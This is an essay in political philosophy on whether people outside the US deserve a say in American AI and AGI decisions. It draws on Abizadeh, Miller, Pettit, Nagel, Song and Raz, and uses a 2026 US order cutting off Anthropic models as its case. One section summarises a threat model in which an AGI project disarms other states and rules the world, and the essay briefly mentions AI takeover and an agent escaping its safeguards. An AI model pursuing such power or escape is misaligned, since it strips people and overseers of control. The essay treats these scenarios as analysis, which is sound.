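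Most people abroad who use American AI have an even weaker claim. Suppose a Nairobi clinic signs a contract with an American supplier under Californian law. Goodin and Arrhenius raise the parallel case of an Australian author who signs with a British publisher under English law, and ask whether she should get a vote on British contract law. Few people would think so, because she agreed to the terms and could have gone elsewhere. The clinic also agreed, but it may not have been able to go elsewhere, and the legal version doesn't take that into account.

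### Abizadeh and Miller on coercion

Coercion gives foreigners a broader claim. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that a state owes outsiders a democratic justification for its border regime. People who believe in democracy hold that a state must justify its coercive power to everyone over whom it exercises that power, and border controls coerce outsiders as well as citizens, with fences, dogs, prisons and deportation. Abizadeh says that a democratic justification requires actual participation, in person or through representatives. It is not enough for officials to sincerely weigh the interests of foreigners, because an enlightened autocrat could do the same.

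He says explicitly that he does not rely on the all-affected principle. It would make his case easier, but he doesn't need it.

The first premise rests on autonomy. Abizadeh follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that an autonomous person needs adequate mental capacities, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion always damages independence and sometimes damages the other two. Suppose a slave has a kind master who leaves her plenty of good options, and she has no wish to leave. She still lacks independence if the master would have her beaten for trying to leave.

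Abizadeh distinguishes being subject to coercion from being coerced. The law against murder coerces only people who would otherwise kill someone, but everyone in the country is subject to it. In the same way, he argues, the Mexican whom guards turn back and the Zambian who has never thought of going to America are both subject to American border law.

The obvious objection is that a democracy is a particular people governing itself, and that controlling membership is part of self-government. Abizadeh replies that we can't assume who the people are, because that is the question at issue. Drawing a line between members and outsiders is an exercise of power over the outsiders, and the line is then used to justify ignoring them. He concludes that the demos has no limits in principle, so either citizens and foreigners must control borders jointly, or a body that represents both must delegate control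 to individual states.

Miller replied to Abizadeh in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010). He distinguishes coercing people from preventing them from doing something, and argues that prevention need not undermine autonomy. In the summary given in Mendoza's *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (2020), a border guard stops someone from doing one specific thing and leaves other options open. On this view, prevention reduces a person's freedom without giving them a right to vote on the matter. Miller makes an exception for prevention that leaves people without an adequate range of options.

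Abizadeh reports two of his examples. In one, Jane tells Peter that she won't go out with him if he picks a certain Thai restaurant. She has ruled out an option, but nobody would call it coercion. In the other, a landowner on a remote Scottish island threatens to have trespassers shot, but most of the people he threatens have no interest in landing there.

In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), Abizadeh changes the first example so that Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter if he goes to the restaurant. This is plainly coercion, even though Peter can still eat anywhere else in town, because Jane threatens force. Miller's version left out that threat, but every state backs its border with one. Abizadeh adds that most criminal law is preventive. A ban on murder, for example, forbids one thing and leaves everything else open. If prevention needs no democratic justification,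 a government could impose much of its criminal code on its own citizens without giving them a vote.

Abizadeh has the stronger argument, because Miller's distinction proves too much. Miller himself had made a similar criticism of Friedrich Hayek in 1989. But the Scottish island example shows that some claims are very weak, and Abizadeh partly accepts this. He would give the weakest rights of participation to foreigners for whom entry is of little value, stronger rights to those for whom it is a valuable option, and stronger still to those who need it to have a decent range of options. Citizens might have the greatest say. So the Zambian in his example has a claim, but it would count for little in a decision about the Mexican border.

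Thomas Nagel, who also ties demands for justification to a state's coercion, uses the idea to confine full duties of justice to fellow citizens.

### Whom the June order bound, and whom it cut off

On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took both models off the market. Anthropic described it in a statement, and an American official confirmed that it came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The order resembled a border control in that it sorted people by citizenship. It used no other criterion, so it covered a Kenyan engineer in San Francisco but not an American in Nairobi.

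The US order bound one American company, Anthropic, but its terms cut off every foreigner's access to the models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the directive covered even the company's own foreign employees but did not ask for a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with concerns about Fable 5's vulnerabilities, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a security review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Brittany Miller, 2026). The models returned the next day.

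The legal version of the principle gives foreign customers no claim over this order, because the order imposed duties on other people and not on them. A bank in Osaka lost the service but did not have to do anything. This is an odd result, since the order named foreigners as its targets because they were foreign.

The answer is less clear on the coercion version. Officials could enforce the order against Anthropic, but they did not threaten the bank. Abizadeh treats physical force as enough to make an act coercive, and leaves open whether other ways of removing someone's options in advance might also count. Switching off a model remotely is a good candidate. But if it counts, any refusal to supply something would seem to count too, and the coercion version would lose its advantage over the all-affected principle. Miller would presumably describe the order as prevention, since the bank lost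 one tool but still had others.

The June order's short duration matters on some views. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a critique of Abizadeh, argues that coercion needs democratic legitimation only towards people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. Nobody abroad chose the order, but it lasted less than three weeks. But the standing power to issue such orders has no end date, and foreign leaders were worried about that power.

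The shutdown cut off Americans too, so they had their own reason to press officials for a quick settlement, and foreigners shared the benefit. That may not happen next time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to check their users' nationality. Companies with such controls could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners, and then nobody who lost access would have a vote in the United States, apart from a few dual citizens.

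### Pettit on domination

At a G7 lunch in Évian-les-Bains a few days after the order, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that Washington could "turn off the switch" on AI that its allies had come to depend on. Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, argued that democracies needed such tools to keep their critical infrastructure safe, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. Macron's complaint was about what the United States could do, so it would have been equally valid even if Washington had never sent the letter.

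The best-known theory of this kind of complaint comes from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Republicanism* (1997), he writes that one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. "Arbitrary" means roughly that the powerful party can act as it pleases, with nothing to force it to respect the interests and opinions of the people affected. In later work, Pettit speaks of power that the people under it do not control.

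Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with her. Pettit thinks she is plainly unfree, because everything she does depends on her master's permission. She has reason to watch his moods, flatter him and keep her opinions to herself, even though he does nothing to make her. Pettit therefore rejects the common view that freedom is the absence of interference, which implies that she is free.

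A second argument starts from Isaiah Berlin's remark that if obstacles reduced people's freedom only when they blocked what people wanted, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. Pettit adds that if only actual interference reduced freedom, a slave could free herself by charming her master into leaving her alone. Charming him may make her life easier, but it does not free her, because he can change his mind at any time.

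Abizadeh remarks that his condition of independence closely resembles Pettit's, but he looks for force, or a threat or authorisation of it, whereas for Pettit the capacity to interfere is enough. This difference matters greatly for AI. When the models came back on 1 July, the interference ended, but American officials kept the power to repeat it. Governments that rely on American models now have a reason to stay on good terms with Washington over trade or defence, even if nobody there ever mentions AI.

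In June, the United States government interfered with sales that both Anthropic and its existing foreign customers wanted, much like a father who can forbid a marriage that both partners want. If the government had only declined to share a technology, it might seem to have interfered with no one, just as Nozick's woman does not dominate her suitors by being able to refuse them. The case would look more like Nozick's if Anthropic itself had decided to leave Kenya for commercial reasons.

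Critics object that on this view everyone is dominated, and so unfree, all the time, because any five strong neighbours could overpower them. The usual answer is that five neighbours without a plan are not a single party able to act, and that the law would punish them if they became one. Neither point applies to the United States, because its government is organised to act and no court protects a Kenyan clinic from a decision to cut it off.

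Pettit's theory does not establish that the clinic's patients should vote in American elections. A dominated party can become free if the power over it disappears, if it gains a way out, or if it gains some control over how others use the power. A second supplier of equal quality would give the clinic a way out. A treaty that guaranteed notice before any withdrawal, enforced by a tribunal, would give the clinic some control. A formal say is one of several remedies, and it becomes more important as the others fail.

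### Forethought's argument that an AGI project could become a world government

The legal and coercion versions give most foreigners little claim now, but would give everyone a claim if an AGI project came to govern the world. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses this possibility in *AGI and World Government* (2026).

The argument assumes that developers can align AGI, meaning they can get it to act as they intend. Somebody in the first successful project must then decide which principles the system will follow. The obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say over how to interpret unclear written principles and whether to change them. The board would then control how the AGI behaves and, by default, how the project's later systems behave.

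The next premise is an intelligence explosion, in which AGI quickly leads to AI far more capable than people. If the explosion is large enough and nobody checks it in time, the project gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, rapidly raise its own army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or stop rivals from building similar systems. At some point, therefore, the project would decide what happens next for everyone, including whether to hand power back to others.

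Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but does not know how fast, how long or how concentrated it would be, and claims only that nobody can rule out an extreme case. "Concentrated" here means that the project could keep improving its AI without relying on outsiders. Forethought also says that bottlenecks might slow progress until competitors catch up, AI that humans fail to align might take over, or governments might coordinate a sensible response. It describes the note as work in progress and calls its implications for governance, including a preference for a coalition of democracies, "weakly held".

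A private company is the least likely kind of organisation to end up governing the world, because its own government can watch it and take control, or threaten to. The June order is a mild example, since one letter made Anthropic withdraw its best products. A government project has no such superior, but foreign states could still threaten war, or withhold parts needed for chipmaking, until they received a copy of the model. They would need to act early, because they would have little leverage over a project that had already automated its own chip supply.

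The weakest step in the argument is from a technical lead to control over other states, because the explosion would have to be fast, long and concentrated, and everyone else would have to react too slowly. But the stakes are high enough that even a modest probability deserves attention. Being able to overrule other governments is also different from governing. A project that could disarm every army but left them all alone would make no laws for foreigners and might not coerce them. It would still dominate them completely, as a kindly master dominates a slave. Forethought remarks that giving power back would be the project's choice, and Pettit objects to exactly that kind of dependence on another's choice.

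Another problem is that if people gain a claim only when they become subject to a power, a world government by AGI would give them one when it was too late to use it. Goodin and Arrhenius discuss a similar difficulty about 17-year-old American men, who will have to register for possible military service at 18. The law does not yet apply to them, but it almost certainly will within a year, and it seems arbitrary to ignore them until then. If near-certainty is enough, a lower probability might be too, and there is no obvious threshold. It makes sense to wait until people are actually subject to a decision if they could reverse it later, but a much lower probability should be enough if the decision might permanently remove their power to object. A foreigner could therefore have a claim over whether and how the project goes ahead even if she thinks a world government is unlikely.

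### The verdicts in the three scenarios

The versions disagree most in scenario B. A patient in Nairobi is not bound by American law just because she depends on the service, and on Miller's view cutting her off would be coercion only if it left her without adequate options. On Pettit's view she already has a complaint. Domination fits her situation best, because the worry is that American officials can withdraw the service at will. Where the table gives her a claim, it covers only the particular power she is under, such as control over exports of AI models, and not American government in general.

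| Version of subjection | A: close rivals | B: dependence on American AI | C: decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound by law | A claim for the few whom American rules address abroad, such as people at foreign chip firms | The same few; dependence adds nothing | Everyone, if the United States makes rules for the world; otherwise still only a few |
| Coerced | A claim for people who face American force or threats; for those who merely lose access, Miller would deny one and Abizadeh leaves it open | As in A, but stronger on both views where a cut-off would leave people without adequate options | Everyone, once the United States uses or threatens force to get its way |
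| Dominated | Little or no claim where people can switch to a rival system | A claim wherever people have no substitute; a second supplier or an enforceable guarantee could satisfy it | Everyone, even if the United States never uses its power |

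## The objection that a nation's technology is its own citizens' business

The Trump administration opposes giving outsiders any control over American AI. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He promised that the Justice Department would watch AI closely and that he would not stifle a technology he described as bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

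Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies at the United Nations in September 2025, as Axios (2025) reported. In New Delhi the following February, he explained that AI governance has to serve the particular needs of particular people, "and so it must be local", according to the White House text of *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He warned other governments that they could lose their "national self-determination" by joining international efforts. The day after Trump's speech, he told the Security Council that countries should make their own rules and that nothing justified a pause or new global institutions, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını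 belirtti*.

Someone could oppose a global regulator but support other ways of giving foreigners a say, such as a treaty that requires the United States to consult Kenya before cutting off a service. But Kratsios's reason for opposing one, that each people should govern AI for itself, counts against most forms of foreign influence over American decisions. Philosophers who give state borders this kind of moral importance are often called statists. They have at least four arguments, each of which can be accepted without the others.

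### Song and Miller on what a democracy needs

Sarah Song, a political theorist at Berkeley, argues in an article subtitled *Why the demos should be bounded by the state* that opening the demos to everyone affected or coerced would damage democracy (Song 2012). In her view, democracy requires political equality, which means equal rights and a real opportunity to use them. People who lack money, information or free time have less influence than their neighbours, even if everyone has one vote. Reducing those inequalities requires courts, schools and redistribution, which in practice require a state.

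It also takes solidarity, by which Song means caring about one another's interests for their own sake. Someone who gives up a strongly held position to reach an agreement expects others to do the same next time. Better-off voters are unlikely to pay for poorer voters' food or medical care if they feel no concern for them.

Song thinks a worldwide demos would be too big to meet either condition. Voter turnout is highest in small countries such as Malta, perhaps because each vote is more likely to matter there, but the studies she cites find that the real difference is between very small countries and all the others. Another study found that larger countries did slightly better on a common index of democracy. Song replies that the index rated Switzerland fully democratic in the 1840s, when no Swiss woman could vote. That is a fair criticism of the index, but it doesn't show that size harms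 democracy. The United States, with over 330 million people, is already too large to have the advantages of a very small country. If Song is right about the border, the reason has more to do with shared institutions than with population size.

She also objects that the all-affected and coercion principles would make the electorate unstable, because different decisions affect different people and each would require a new electorate. People would spend most of their energy arguing about who may vote, and representatives would not know whom they answered to. Theuns adds, in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, that whoever applied the test of membership would be making political decisions, and the legitimacy of those decisions would also be in question.

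A permanent body that dealt only with training the most powerful models would largely avoid the problem of a constituency that keeps changing. Its constituency would be enormous, but if such training risks a global catastrophe, it puts the same people at risk every time.

Miller developed a similar view in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) and restated it in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020). He distinguishes who takes part in a decision, where it applies, and which subjects the deciding body may rule on. Oxford City Council, for instance, can decide about rubbish collection but not about health services. When a decision causes problems for outsiders, letting them vote is therefore only one remedy. The body could also limit where its rules apply or hand the subject to another level of government. Miller mostly advises states that legislate for the whole world to stop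 and make reciprocal arrangements with other states instead.

Miller also argues for keeping the same people together over many decisions. The minority loses any single vote, but over a long series each person can expect to be on the winning side more often than not, as long as the same majority doesn't win every time. Political equality therefore needs a lasting group whose basic interests are connected, and existing states usually come closest to being such a group.

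But this argument depends on the losers of one vote being able to win later votes that make up for it. If the decision to train an AGI cannot be undone, they may never do so, and this is as true of an outvoted Ohioan as of a Kenyan. Miller also accepts that decisions on some subjects should move to a higher level when people's interests are closely intertwined. His example is fishing quotas, which a local, national or regional body might set. A technology that could transform every labour market, or kill everyone, connects the interests of Americans and Kenyans more closely than fishing does.

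In the meantime, Miller thinks outsiders can demand due consideration. A job applicant has a great deal at stake in an appointment and can demand that the selection committee judge her fairly, but nobody thinks she should sit on it. This seems right, and it explains why having a large stake does not always mean having a vote. But due consideration is worth little if nobody can check whether it took place. A rejected applicant who suspects bias can often complain to someone outside the committee, while a Kenyan who wants to know whether American officials considered her clinic at all faces a secret framework and has nowhere to complain.

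### Nagel's argument from a shared state

In *The Problem of Global Justice*, Nagel (2005) distinguishes two kinds of duty. Everyone has humanitarian duties to everyone else, such as relieving extreme suffering and respecting basic rights. Duties to prevent unfair inequality hold only among people who share a state. A state forces its citizens to obey its laws, but it also makes those laws in their name, so citizens are both subject to the laws and supposedly their joint authors. Because the state expects citizens to uphold the laws as their own, they can ask why those laws leave some of them worse off than others.

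In *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, a critique of Nagel, Mráz (2010) identifies two conditions that Nagel sets for demands of justice to apply. An authority must coerce people, and the effects it imposes must be attributable to those people. No global authority meets both, so on Nagel's view a Kenyan's poverty can create urgent humanitarian duties for Americans, but the gap between average incomes in the two countries is not in itself an injustice.

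Nagel was writing about economic justice, so applying his argument to AGI takes an extra step. A statist can say that demands for political equality have the same source as demands for economic justice. On this view, an American is entitled to an equal vote because Congress makes laws for her and in her name. Congress doesn't claim to speak for Kenyans, so they can't make the same demand.

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel replied a year later in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* (2006). They think that even without a world state, international institutions can create duties stronger than humanitarian ones but weaker than the full equality owed to fellow citizens. They discuss the International Labour Organization and the World Trade Organization. A country is legally free to leave the WTO, but it would lose so much trade that it has no real choice. Its citizens live under WTO rules much as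 they live under domestic ones. They can reasonably expect the people who write those rules to consider their interests, though not to give them an equal vote.

A country that depends on American AI seems to be in a similar position to a WTO member. But governments joined the WTO and run it together, whereas the Commerce Department is an American agency that applies American law. A statist could say that the United States has no joint institution with Kenya on AI and so owes Kenya only humanitarian duties.

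That reply would be more convincing if American officials weren't asking other countries to rely on American technology. In New Delhi, Kratsios told them that no country could realistically be self-sufficient in AI, urged them to adopt the best components available, and offered American financing and technical volunteers. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg made a similar appeal on 25 June, while the Commerce Department's order was still keeping Anthropic's strongest models off the market. He criticised governments that wanted to control every layer of the supply chain and offered them "innovation sovereignty" instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A government that persuades others to depend on it owes them more than it owes people who merely want its products. At a minimum, it owes them some warning and an explanation when it withdraws those products.

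In scenario C, where the United States could overrule every other state, Nagel's premises begin to support foreigners' claims. An American AGI project that made and enforced rules for the world would coerce everyone, which satisfies one of his two conditions. His other condition, that those coerced are asked to accept the rules as their own, is harder to meet. Nagel thinks a state can enforce its immigration rules against foreigners, provided it respects their basic rights, because it doesn't ask them to accept those rules as their own. (Abizadeh, discussed in the previous section, thinks coercion at the border is enough to give foreigners a claim.) Read strictly, this condition would reward brutality, because a conqueror could avoid all demands for equality by never pretending to rule on behalf of the conquered.

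Nagel partly avoids this result. He says that a colonial power that claims authority over a population expects people to uphold its laws, so in a sense it rules in their name even though they don't make the laws. An AGI project that governed the world would almost certainly claim such authority, and its subjects could then demand justice on Nagel's terms. They could not do so if the project disarmed everyone and claimed no authority. The theory seems to need changing here, since people ruled by force alone have more to complain about than people whose rulers at least offer a justification.

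Some recent statists face the same difficulty. In *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, Rodin (2025) argues that a democracy has to justify itself only to its own citizens, and that Abizadeh's wider demand would leave the question of legitimacy permanently open. Rodin draws on Bernard Williams, but Williams held that a state must be able to offer a justification to each person over whom it claims authority. A state that claimed authority over the whole world would therefore have to be able to justify itself to everyone.

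Nagel also suspects that global justice will come only after powerful states have built unjust global institutions, because people need a central power before they can make demands of it. Something like this happened in Europe, where kings centralised power and their subjects later fought for a share of it. It would be reckless to count on the same sequence with AGI, because a government with an automated economy and army would not need its subjects' taxes and labour, or soldiers who might refuse to fire, as kings did.

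### Paying for a project and bearing its risks

Another argument is based on ownership. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. He was promoting American products, but the figure can also support a claim to control. Investors could lose much of that money, and American towns host the data centres and share their electricity with them. If the people who pay for a technology and bear its risks should make the decisions about it, a Kenyan who has done neither has no right to a say.

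There is a lot of truth in this objection, since people who built nothing can't simply vote themselves the profits. But it gives the American public a weaker claim than it seems to. Most of the $700 billion is private money, so the argument supports control by shareholders, and an American with no shares has paid no more than the Kenyan. Some of the shareholders are foreign, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns stakes in Microsoft and Alphabet. The argument would suit a government AGI project better, since American taxpayers would fund it.

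The objection's appeal to risk is harder to defend. If bearing a project's risks gives someone a right to make decisions about it, then everyone AGI might kill has that right. Investors choose to take a risk and can expect a return, whereas people abroad face the risk of a catastrophe without having agreed to it and may get no share of the profits.

The companies' leaders do not seem to think that owners should decide alone. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the United Nations in the week of Trump's speech, and the heads of major AI firms pleaded with it to set controls on the technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because established companies sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and their leaders can ask for regulation without accepting that foreigners have a right to it.

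The way states have dealt with harm that crosses borders is a useful guide to this objection. From the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The United States complained, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to accept controls on its operation. Canadian ownership of the land and the plant was no defence. However, the remedy did not include a right for the Washington farmers to vote in Canadian elections.

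Statists can accept this outcome because it protects outsiders without enlarging the demos. Every people has a right to self-determination, so no people can use that right to justify injuring another. The Trail ruling is hard to apply to AGI, however, because the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury. The farmers could point to damaged crops and collect damages. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody alive to pay or receive compensation, so a rule against harm has to apply before the injury occurs.

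European states have a rule of this kind for factories and power stations. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border must notify its neighbour and study the effects. It must also give people in the affected area abroad the same opportunity to comment as its own public. If such a rule had been in force when Sweden chose the site for the Barsebäck nuclear plant, people in Copenhagen would have had a formal hearing, though no vote. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Extending the idea to AGI would be difficult because the affected area is the whole world, but the convention shows that states can accept a duty to hear foreigners while keeping the final decision for themselves.

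### Defence and the duty to give reasons

A government has a special duty to defend its own citizens. The statist argument from defence is that this duty forbids the United States to let outsiders influence a technology that its survival may depend on. Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that Trump told the General Assembly whoever masters AI first wins.

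The outsiders include adversaries. China has about a sixth of the world's people, but they cannot vote freely, so any say that Americans gave them would in practice go to the Chinese government. Even friendly governments leak secrets, and consulting them takes time. In scenario A, where rivals are only months behind, a leak or a long delay could end the United States' lead. Someone who thinks that a Chinese AGI would be a disaster for the world, including Kenya, has a good reason to limit the number of decision-makers.

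This is a strong reason not to share secrets, but a weaker reason not to explain decisions. At the same session of the General Assembly, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua. A government could do that without handing over a model or the method for training it. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles, because a misunderstanding could have started a nuclear war. Neither side had to reveal how its missiles worked.

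The Medicare breach is a smaller example. A prompt warning to Australia would not have helped anyone build a rival to OpenAI's model.

It isn't always easy to warn people without revealing secrets. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its safeguards might help an attacker do the same, and a rival could learn from a list of dangerous capabilities which ones are possible. Governments may have to share some information only with officials who have security clearance, or delay publishing it. Congress already oversees American intelligence agencies this way, so secrecy limits public participation but doesn't rule it out.

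The argument from defence also applies to other countries. If the duty to protect Americans justifies seeking a lead large enough for the United States to overrule everyone else, then the duty to protect Chinese, Indian and French citizens justifies their governments in trying to prevent that lead. Kratsios himself called strategic autonomy "a necessity for independent nations". The argument gives no reason why Americans should have that autonomy and others should lose it. It supports keeping up with rivals in scenario A far better than it supports holding power over the whole world in scenario C.

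### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

People who doubt that foreigners have a claim can point to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It changed the prospects of everyone on earth, and no foreigner voted on it. Doubters can argue that if this was acceptable, foreigners need no vote on AGI either.

Hardly any Americans had a say in the Manhattan Project either. It cost about $2 billion, but only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. So if the precedent shows that foreigners have no democratic claim over a strategic technology, it shows that Americans have none either, which conflicts with the statist view that American citizens should be in charge.

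Britain had a formal say in whether the United States used the atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, a month before Hiroshima. The agreement gave no voice to the British public, who knew nothing about it, or to the Japanese. But it shows that the United States could share a veto over its most secret weapon during a world war and still finish the project.

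After the Second World War, American leaders treated the atomic bomb as partly other countries' business. In 1946 they proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union objected to the terms and the plan failed. The Americans may have been partly seeking an advantage, because their rivals would have had to accept inspections before the United States disarmed, but they also thought that a technology this dangerous called for some kind of international control.

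What happened in the past can't settle who had a right to a say. In 1945 hundreds of millions of people in European colonies had no vote on the governments that ruled them, and few people would now argue that they had no claim to one. The Manhattan Project is most useful as a precedent for emergencies. It began when its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and a worldwide consultation would have been absurd in those circumstances. An American government with good evidence of a similar threat from a rival AGI could make the same case for acting quickly and in secret.

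The case would be weaker once the threat had passed, and it is weaker still for AGI, for two reasons. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, whereas a decisive advantage in AI might never end. The Manhattan Project also produced a weapon, which other countries did not need to run their hospitals or banks, but many people abroad already use American AI. By Kratsios's own figures, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States.

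### The duties that statists accept

Statists deny that foreigners should vote on American decisions, but few think that Americans may treat foreigners as they like. Nagel holds that humanitarian duties cover basic rights everywhere, so he would condemn an AGI project that used its power to starve or terrorise people abroad. Miller thinks states should give due consideration to outsiders' interests, and that their laws should reach no further than self-defence requires. He also accepts that negotiated international rules can be legitimate even if no electorate controls them directly.

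Song admits that American power is hard to escape and that perhaps virtually everyone lives under the threat of American coercion. She therefore keeps the affected-interests and coercion principles as supplements to her view. Her remedies start with treaties in which states limit what they do to one another. She also discusses Miller's proposal to let a country's representatives speak, but not vote, in a foreign legislature whose decisions coerce or affect that country's citizens. She warns that a powerful state might listen politely and change nothing.

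A statist can use these duties to criticise much of what happened in 2026, including the Medicare breach, without having to give foreigners a vote. The same duties are grounds to fault the June order, because the United States gave no public sign that it had considered foreign customers' interests.

In scenario C the statist position becomes much more demanding. Statists believe that each people should govern itself through its own state, but if the United States had a decisive advantage, every other people could do so only with American permission. A consistent statist should therefore want the United States to avoid gaining such an advantage, or to accept binding limits on its use before gaining it. Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted to win the race and rejected international control, so he applies statism to American independence while neglecting the independence of other peoples.

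## The defence that a benevolent United States would use AGI well for all

A more generous defence of American control than Trump's holds that everyone else would gain too if the United States won the AI race. If the United States used AGI well for Kenyans as well as Americans, it would matter much less that Kenyans had no vote. This argument appeals to output legitimacy, and it has force because a person with malaria probably wants a cure more than a vote.

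### Scharpf and Raz on what good results can justify

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced the distinction between input and output legitimacy in 1970. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, explains it through Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, which citizens have reason to obey because the laws express their own wishes. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, which they have reason to obey because it solves problems that they cannot solve individually, through markets or through voluntary cooperation. Scharpf later gave output legitimacy priority, on the grounds that solving such problems is the basic justification for having rulers.

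This seems to help a benevolent superpower, but on Scharpf's account even excellent results would not make its power fully legitimate. He counts constitutional rights, independent courts and accountability to voters as part of output legitimacy, because they stop rulers from using their power for other ends. He also thinks that both kinds of legitimacy presuppose a people with a shared identity. In his example, the German central bank's interest rates could cause unemployment in France, where nobody had legitimated the decision. A Kenyan who loses access to an American model is in a similar position, because they cannot vote any American official out of office.

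Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to the defence. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is justified if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. Most patients do better by following a drug regulator's rulings than by guessing which pills are safe, but an expert pharmacologist may not. The same regulator can therefore have authority over one person but not another. Raz added that on some matters, such as whom to befriend, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

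Suppose American officials used AGI to work out which biological experiments could start a pandemic, and issued rules against them. A laboratory in Nairobi might be much less likely to kill people if it followed those rules. On Raz's test, the officials would then have authority over the laboratory on that subject, although no Kenyan had voted for them. They would not gain authority over what Kenyan schools teach, where a people's own choice matters more. The test therefore supports American authority on some subjects, which is far less than a general right to control AGI.

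Raz acknowledges in *The Problem of Authority* that many readers found this account too thin. He discusses the objection that political authority needs a special bond between government and governed, perhaps through consent or membership of a community. Kenyans have neither bond with the US government. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test also fails to capture what makes democratic authority legitimate. For example, a dictator with better judgement than any parliament could pass it.

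### Kindleberger, Kagan and Ikenberry on a leading state

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave a reason why the world might need one dominant country. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabiliser would have bought other countries' unsold goods and lent to them in a panic. Such stability is a public good, because countries benefit whether or not they help to pay for it. Each therefore prefers to leave the cost to others, though a very large state may gain enough to pay anyway.

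Some uses of AGI fit this argument. Repairing a flaw in software used worldwide protects Kenyan banks that paid nothing for the repair, and stopping a terrorist from releasing an engineered virus protects people in other countries too. Access to a model does not fit, because its supplier can cut off anyone. Kindleberger's argument supports American leadership against catastrophes better than it supports American control over who shares the gains. The political scientist Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1985 that a small group of states can sometimes supply even true public goods together, and that a dominant state may force others to pay for them.

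Robert Kagan, a historian and foreign-policy writer, made a broader case for American power. In a 1996 essay on the Carnegie Endowment's website, he and the editor William Kristol called for "benevolent global hegemony". They wanted the first aim of US foreign policy to be preserving and enlarging American predominance. In "The Benevolent Empire" (1998), Kagan argued that this predominance was good for most of the world's people, because Americans tended to see their own interests in the security and prosperity of others. He thought critics who wanted several great powers had no better arrangement to offer.

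Kagan asks foreigners to rely on American character, while John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, emphasises rules. *After Victory* (2001) argues that a state that wins a major war and wants its order to last has a reason to limit its own power. It can do so by joining institutions that give weaker states a voice and make it harder to break promises. Weaker states then cooperate because they have less to fear. Ikenberry thinks that the United States did this after 1945 through NATO and the institutions that managed trade and money. Allies could also observe the American political system and lobby within it.

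### Aschenbrenner's version for AGI

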